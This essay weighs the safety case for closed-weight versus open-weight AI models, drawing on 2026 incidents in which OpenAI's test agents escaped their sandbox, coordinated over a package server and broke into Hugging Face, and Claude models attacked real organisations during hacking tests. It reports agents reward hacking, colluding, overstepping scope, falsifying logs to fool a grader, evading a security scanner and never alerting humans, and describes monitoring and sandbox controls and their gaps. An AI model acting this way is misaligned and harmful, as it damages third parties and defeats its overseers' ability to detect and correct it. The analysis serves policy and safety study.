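# What incidents involving proprietary AI models show about the safety case for closed weights

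## The claim that closed models are easier to control

A modern AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well at predicting text and completing tasks. The finished weights determine how the model responds to users' input. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that only a few companies can afford it, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

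A company that has trained a model has to decide who may have a copy. Some developers put the weights online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Examples are DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi, both from China, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers, or a partner's, and sell access to the model, which makes it closed, or proprietary. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Many open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

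Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own computers without sending data to the developer, and can keep running it after the developer has replaced it with a newer model. The largest models still need expensive hardware. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. A university might do this to adapt a model to a language that the big companies neglect, and someone else might do it to stop a model from refusing to help with malware.

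Customers of a closed model never hold the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). The developer's software can inspect, log or refuse each request, or check the answer before sending it back. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Claude's maker Anthropic automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of openness that runs from systems a company reserves for its own staff, through hosted and API access, to full release of weights, data and code. A model reserved for staff has no customers to monitor but can still do damage.

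### Five claims in one argument

"Closed models are safer" packs several claims together, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing:

1. Safeguards stay attached to the model, because users cannot get at the weights to remove them.
2. The developer can monitor how people use the model.
3. The developer can limit access to suitable people.
4. The developer can withdraw access and fix flaws after release.
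5. The developer is a competent and careful custodian.

Considerable research supports the claim about safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone running an open model can switch off safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Fine-tuning undoes the safeguards inside it, chiefly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to defeat even fine-tuning methods designed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues report that people have already tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

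Closed models are easier to control than open ones, but users still bypass their safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past refusals and filters. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, acknowledge that some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, which can override its guardrails. (Their framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.) The gap could also narrow. The AI Security Institute, with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that removing harmful material from the training data protected against malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. It is hard to get a model to use knowledge it never had, although Tse and colleagues note that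 a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot see what they do with it, spot a pattern of abuse or trace an attack back to a user. The provider of a closed model has logs of requests and answers, but it may have little idea what happened to an answer after it left the server. Tse and colleagues concede that a provider's view of downstream use "remains narrow". Monitoring also requires someone to read the logs, or build a system that does, and then act on what turns up.

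The same framework sorts potential users into four tiers by access: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors whose resources match the model developer's. An open release reaches all four at once. A professional team can also remove the safeguards and republish the altered model for people who lack the skill to do so. The developer of a closed model can check customers' identities, or give a powerful capability to vetted security teams while withholding it from the public, which is known as trusted access. These controls depend on how well the developer can tell suitable users from unsuitable ones. For example, a filter that cannot distinguish someone investigating a break-in from someone attempting one will block both.

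Casper and colleagues illustrate the power to withdraw a model by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then one of its chatbot models. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the same flaw had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it and published a better one, but the copies already downloaded would have stayed in use. The comparison supports the claim that flaws are easier to fix in closed models. But the GPT-4o episode also counts somewhat against the claim about careful custody, because OpenAI released a harmful product and learned of the problem from outsiders.

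The last claim is usually assumed rather than argued for. The other four describe powers, which are useful only if whoever holds them is willing and able to use them well. The assumption often appears only in a brief phrase. Casper and colleagues, for example, explain that "risk-conscious developers" can fix hazards in closed models. Tse and colleagues say that closed models can tolerate higher risk thresholds than open ones because restricted access reduces some of the danger, and they add in brackets that this assumes "effective internal governance". Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, yet calls the instinct to centralise access one of the least examined assumptions in the debate.

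A smaller literature examines how companies use their own models internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that the models frontier companies use internally pose different, and sometimes greater, risks than released systems. One reason is that staff may work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public version's safety filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the concern that insiders could misuse a very capable system without outside oversight. The safeguards on the public product don't address either risk.

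### Three sources of harm

It helps to sort incidents by where the harm started. First-party risk comes from the developer's own conduct, including how it trains and tests its models, how its staff use them, and what products it decides to sell. Third-party misuse comes from outsiders who deliberately use a model to do harm. Theft or leakage means that the weights, or access to a restricted model, get out against the developer's wishes.

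The controls that closed weights give a developer mainly address misuse by third parties. Screening customers does little about an experiment that the company runs on itself, because no customer is involved. If the weights are stolen, the thief can do everything that a downloader of an open model can do, and the developer loses its safeguards, its logs and its ability to recall that copy. Defenders and independent researchers, who would have access to an open model, get none unless the thief publishes the weights. Protection against this kind of misuse therefore depends almost entirely on custody again, meaning how well the developer guarded the weights.

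People who assess open releases mostly ask about marginal risk, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as how much a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Marginal risk depends on the baseline used for comparison. A model that gives attackers only what they could easily get elsewhere carries little marginal risk, even if its abilities look alarming in isolation.

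### The dispute of July 2026

These arguments became a public fight in the summer of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. One option was to sanction Chinese companies that officials accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Then it emerged that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during an internal test. Although the accident involved closed models, it made supporters of open ones nervous. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) explains that observers put open models only some months behind, so people expected models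 with similar abilities and removable guardrails to be available for download before long.

On 24 July Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies had signed, according to Fortune (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 by 2 August. Anthropic was not among them. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Of the five claims, they largely concede those about monitoring and withdrawal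 and dispute the one about custody.

Nvidia followed on 27 July with the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to build open cybersecurity tools. Its members include Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says that the world needs both open and closed models, and that misuse is a real risk of open models but not unique to them. It asks policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets, and warns that blanket restrictions would leave security dependent on a few closed providers.

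Both initiatives rest on two older arguments for openness that do not depend on anyone's sales. One is outside scrutiny. Researchers who hold the weights can check a developer's statements against the model's behavior, and some research on a model's internals is impossible through an API. The letter's signatories compare this with open-source software, where many people inspecting the code find many bugs. The comparison is weaker for repairs, because a corrected open model helps only those who choose to install it. Published weights also reveal little about how a company trained the model or what went wrong during its tests, so they are only a partial check on first-party risk, even at companies that release the weights of every model they make.

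The other argument is about power. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest case for open models. Konwinski objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier and which research is permissible. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, applies the usual point about irreversibility to restrictions on open models, arguing that they would be easy to impose but that the resulting concentration of power and loss of safety research would be far harder to undo. That seems right as far as it goes, although a later government could repeal a law but could not recall a published file.

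Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said open models potentially carry a higher risk because guardrails are very difficult to apply, use is difficult to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights. But he argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since dangerous users are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. His greater fear was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models, a risk he considered the same whether the weights were open or closed. He supported tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open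 and closed.

Amodei's main disagreement with the letter is over who gains from wide access. He doubted that defenders necessarily do, and gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. In his view, testing should determine whether open models are riskier. He would also apply the tests to closed models, which is a significant concession because it implies that a developer's own word is not enough. But testing before release only partly addresses custody, since OpenAI's models got out while the company was testing them.

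Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open-weight models: Nvidia profits from every additional model that needs chips, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The pattern is imperfect, since Google and OpenAI also rely mostly on closed models but signed the letter. A self-interested argument can also be correct.

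The UK AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell, considers both sides in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month. The paper credits open models with private hosting, low cost, a stable base that no provider can alter or discontinue, and kinds of safety research that need the weights, including some of the institute's own. It also lists the controls that are permanently lost on release: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, deciding who has access, and withdrawing the model. In a small example of how little control remains, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the institute's testers asked again a few times.

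The institute sees the months by which open models trail closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to repair weaknesses before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. How useful that time is depends on what the closed developers do with it. If a company's strongest model escapes a test, or a thief copies it, defenders have less time to prepare.

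## OpenAI's test models break into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into some of its internal systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. They had been taking an internal hacking test when they found a way onto the internet.

OpenAI published the fullest account, a technical report, on 26 August, and summarised it for general readers in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their agreement with OpenAI let the company remove non-public information from their text. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, organisations that study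 dangerous behaviour in AI models.

### The test

According to Willison, a paper of 11 May 2026 described ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent is given a piece of software with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to get a secret string, called a flag. An agent here is a copy of a model that issues commands to a computer, reads the results and carries on until it finishes or runs out of budget.

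OpenAI runs tests like this to measure a model's maximum hacking ability, which helps it decide what safeguards a product needs. It switched off the classifiers, the filters that stop customers from using its models for high-risk hacking, because they would have kept the test from measuring that maximum.

To contain the agents, OpenAI relied on sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. But agents working on software often need to install packages, so OpenAI let them do so through an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. That server could reach the internet, and a great many supposedly separate agents shared it.

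### Warnings from May to July

The first file that an agent left on the package server dates from 20 April, during training and well before the July tests. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. Four days later another agent, which was missing a protein database file, deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

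By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. On the same day, other agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the site. These agents were running in an unrelated workload with some permitted web access. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode led to the July intrusion. Still, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access about six weeks before the intrusion.

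Agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server on 26 June. The next day a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders investigated the next day and found an administrator-level break-in. They opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the server, blocked the known route to administrator rights and told JFrog about the flaw. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that a message board existed or what it meant. Responders had identified one on 27 June, and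 another team had seen signs of it in May, but this information apparently did not reach the people who decided whether to continue testing.

Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

### The intrusion

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which were not involved in the incident. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help on the rebuilt package server. Within hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on this message board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

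Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research prototype and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The prototype was similar in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of employees used it. OpenAI (2026) initially called it a "pre-release model", then explained in an update of 28 July that it had never been meant for release. The Sol agents played a smaller part, but one repeated an attack that let it run commands on a Hugging Face server, and another copied some private data into a public dataset. The Sol agents ran without classifiers and with fewer safeguards than the version customers use.

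OpenAI's first announcement described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated grader. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the board. However, they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified about 60 as mainly looking for clues about the grader and about 30 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, though the researchers did not have time to check the classification closely. OpenAI's version of the test did not check which flaw the agents had used, so they could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

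On 9 July agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and made it their base outside OpenAI. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing system, first to extract secrets and then to run their own commands. In under 13 hours they went from running code in a single worker process to having administrator-level control in several clusters of servers.

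By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They also altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached released software. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces part of Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. By that account, the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related test. The damage to Hugging Face's users was slight compared with the access the agents had gained, in good part because of what the agents were looking for. Someone who wanted to plant malicious code in popular models would have used the same access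 differently.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few withdrew, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from the hijacked application. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, more than 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

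### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, from a combination of security signals that language models in its monitoring system had sorted through. Most of the leading agents had already stopped running early on 12 July, probably because some process at OpenAI ended them, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, described an attack run from start to finish by an autonomous system and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. The company could not tell whether the model behind the attack was a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one.

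Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI read news of the breach and contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data had been affected.

OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, while the ExploitGym test was still running and agents were attacking the company's research systems. In the hours after the alarm, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alarm. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up, and its investigators had found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage. That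 was how OpenAI learned that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

The announcement of 21 July said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate only in a narrow sense. The team noticed agents attacking OpenAI's own network, but this was six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

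*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who urged OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the case. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compared the attack with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a lab. A commenter on Schneier's post replied that intent would be harder to prove this time and that the case looked more like recklessness. The technical report of 26 August provided much of the detail that critics had asked for, including some that reflects badly on OpenAI.

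### Why it happened

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to training. Trial-and-error training rewards a model for completing tasks, but the model can also get the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original into its answer and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype and found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more frequent as training went on.

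The test gave the models many opportunities to act on this tendency. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, so some of the unsolved tasks may have been impossible rather than just too hard for current models. OpenAI had also given some agents far more room to reason than its products allow, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

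Communication between the models also contributed to the break-in. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they extended the habit to unapproved channels. They also followed one another's instructions too readily. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission.

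The technical report calls all this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Even if the combination was rare, the individual events were not. Agents had been cheating in training, leaving each other messages since May and reaching the internet without permission, and the company had seen some of this as it happened. *The road ahead* is franker and concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

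OpenAI also blames missing safeguards, and it has tried to estimate how much they would have helped. After the incident, it built an evaluation to measure how often models compromise outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. A second model that reviews risky commands before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions OpenAI replayed. The company says the monitoring it had in place by late August, which scans models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

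These results suggest that the accident was avoidable, though they probably overstate somewhat how well the safeguards work. The 100-fold figure comes from preliminary experiments and shows how far the rate can fall, which may be further than it usually does. The monitoring result is for the system OpenAI had in August, when it already knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if it leads someone to act, and the 27 June alert did not.

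OpenAI had to turn off the filters that refuse hacking requests, because the tests consisted of such requests. But it could have monitored the tests without lowering the models' scores, using software that reads along and alerts a human. Before July, OpenAI already monitored most of its employees' use of coding agents and many of its large training runs this way. It had not extended the monitoring to these tests, in which agents trained to persist were attacking software.

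In response, OpenAI removed the package server from its research sandboxes, tightened their isolation and cut back their network access. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as Sol whenever they use tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also teaching models to stop and report a broken task. It paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. Other measures, such as fully automatic shutdown, were only planned at that point.

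### The escape disclosed on 20 July

On the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own tests, it also published an account of a different model escaping a sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, about two months earlier. Like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, this model could work alone for very long periods, but OpenAI's reports do not connect the two.

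OpenAI had set the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to OpenAI's internal Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox blocked the upload, and earlier models had given up when this happened. This model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published the result.

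OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records cite it. One of those records came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. As far as the account shows, the leak harmed nobody outside OpenAI. But it shows that a model's output can leak even when its weights stay private, and that a company cannot recall a result once others have copied it.

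In another case, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the computers that ran an evaluation, and worked around a security scanner that blocked it. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. It then restored access for a limited group of staff and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

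OpenAI presents this as a success for cautious internal use, and it largely was, because the company noticed the behaviour, stopped, and made a fix before continuing. But it had restored access several weeks before 20 July, so it had probably already learned that long-running models break out of sandboxes, and built a monitor for this, when it restarted ExploitGym without such a monitor.

### What the case does to the five claims

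The incident is consistent with the usual claim that safeguards stay attached to a closed model, because no customer removed them from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI removed them itself, for a defensible reason, and the model that then attacked Hugging Face was in important respects the one that customers use safely every day. The claim therefore means that only the developer can remove the safeguards, and a developer has to do so regularly to find out what its models can do.

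Monitoring was less effective. OpenAI controlled the computers the models ran on and recorded their commands and reasoning, so it had a far better view of them than any provider has of an ordinary customer. Hugging Face still noticed the break-in first, using only its own systems. OpenAI's records were valuable afterwards. Once OpenAI looked, it needed about a day to connect its models to the break-in, and it could later give the outside investigators around 1,300 transcripts. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on private hardware, Hugging Face might never have learned which model it was.

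It is also unclear how far a developer can trust such records. Many agents tried to falsify the logs of their own actions to deceive the grader, and Wijk and colleagues found small, experimental falsifications in about 7% of their transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but a company that relies on monitoring would need to find out whether they do.

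Restricting access to suitable people made no difference, since there is no sign that any of the prototype's few users meant harm.

OpenAI managed to withdraw the models, though slowly. Stopping the tests stopped the agents, because the models were running at OpenAI even as their commands travelled across the internet, and the technical report describes no copying of their weights. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the work that used the prototype's family of models and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI could not have withdrawn the models if their weights had been published, though a developer of open-weight models could also lock away a prototype that it had not yet released. Closed weights have a more lasting advantage for Sol, because OpenAI can still change the instructions, filters and monitoring for everyone who uses it.

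The incident plainly damages the remaining part of the safety case, the claim that developers keep careful custody of their models. OpenAI had ample funding, a security team, advance warnings and a specific alert, yet it let its models attack another company and learned of the attack from the victim. It deserves credit for its later openness, which included commissioning outside investigators and publishing the embarrassing June decision, and for delaying valuable research. But it took these steps after a disclosure by Hugging Face, and the case for closed weights needs a developer that catches such attacks before they harm others.

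### Could an open-weight developer have had the same accident?

The same accident could almost certainly have happened at a company that plans to publish its weights. Such a company also trains by trial and error, and it has the same reason to test for hacking with the filters off. None of the causes depended on what OpenAI meant to do with the weights afterwards. *The road ahead* predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable abilities, so more developers will be in a position to have such an accident. The case therefore doesn't support the idea that open developers are more careful. Closed developers have had this kind of accident more than once, as Anthropic's tests also show, but that could be simply because the models best able to break out of a sandbox are for now mostly closed.

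Publishing weights would not have exposed the problem either, because the secrets that mattered were training records, alerts and a decision by on-call staff, none of which comes with published weights. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded from the incident that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He has a point about secrecy, and Hugging Face did rely on an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack.

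Releasing a model's weights also means this kind of accident can happen in more places. Anyone with a capable open model and enough hardware can run ExploitGym in whatever sandbox they have built. Few could match OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents running for days, and that scale mattered because the agents pooled discoveries that none of them would have made alone. Smaller operators would probably have smaller accidents, but there might be nobody monitoring their runs.

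Carelessness also does more harm when a developer publishes the weights. OpenAI's agents showed the relevant behaviour in May, but the company did not act on it properly until late July. An equally slow open-weight developer might have released the model in between and discovered the fault only after losing control of the copies.

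## Claude models attack real organisations during tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems.

Anthropic disclosed the three incidents on 30 July. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The company contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

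### An open connection

All the cases came from environments built by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic test its models. As in OpenAI's tests, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret string. Each prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. None of the prompts listed the systems that the model was allowed to attack.

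Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and misuse monitoring that protect its public models, for the same reason as OpenAI. The models still had their usual safety training. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the runs had ended. Neither company noticed the open connection until the July search.

OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in a server. The Claude models had no barrier to break through, and according to Anthropic they got into their victims' systems with basic techniques. This kind of accident therefore requires much less skill from a model than OpenAI's did, so it could also happen at companies whose models are well behind the best. It is also easier to prevent, because someone could have tested the connection before starting.

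### What the models reached

Anthropic judged in July that Claude Opus 4.7 had done the most damage. In four runs of one test, the model failed to complete the task against a fictional company and then came across a real company with almost the same name. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. That run ended when the company's server stopped responding. In all four runs, the model noted in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

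Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install code. The package targeted a fictional company, but 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the registry was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It was still preparing another package when time ran out.

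An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours, as configured. The model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded it was a complete replica. It then broke into one organisation's systems, downloaded files and left a remote-control script behind. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

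The remaining incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's testing software. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it gained administrator access to an outside party's machine, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its budget.

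Anthropic's July search missed the January incident because it skipped a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, which it had asked to review the cases independently. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

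This partly supports the claim that a closed developer can monitor its models. Without the transcripts, the victims might never have learned what had happened. But a developer of open-weight models could keep equally good records of its own tests. Anthropic also held the January transcripts for about seven months and began looking through them only after another company's accident.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

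In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, so it "arguably reasonably" assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it examined, was the only one to stop.

By 31 August Anthropic's explanation was changing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task alongside the security failures. In it, the company also concedes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

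Anthropic published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September. It now thought the models had two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

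Anthropic reached this view partly by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the attack, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time during the attack. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the real internet when it was not pursuing its plan.

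The researchers also edited what the model had just seen at several points in the run and restarted it from there. Adding signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, raised the share of re-runs in which it acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%, but it took the next step towards the attack about as often as before. An explicit statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading to the real registry, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated one instead.

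Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder had come three steps earlier. These runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work, so a sentence at the start of a model's instructions may not be enough to control it.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to attack. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of re-runs in which the model accessed the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was read-only. An explicit note from the operator cut the share to zero. A clear statement of scope might well have prevented the most damaging of the cases disclosed in July.

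The research model's good behaviour was partly luck. When Anthropic re-ran the moment where the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when the researchers gave it a permitted way to abandon a broken task, it always did so within four steps of losing its target. Together with Opus 4.6's repeated attempts to quit, this suggests that the tests caused part of the problem by giving the models no permitted way to abandon an impossible task.

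The July and September explanations are therefore compatible. Anthropic still believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. But the later analysis matters more for the argument about closed weights, because a fault in a model is present wherever the model is used, while a faulty test environment affects only its users.

Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it says that leaving deliberately impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The company had trained two versions. One practised on these tasks, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The other did not, and its training also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training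 runs. Employees found it much easier to use, and Anthropic chose it.

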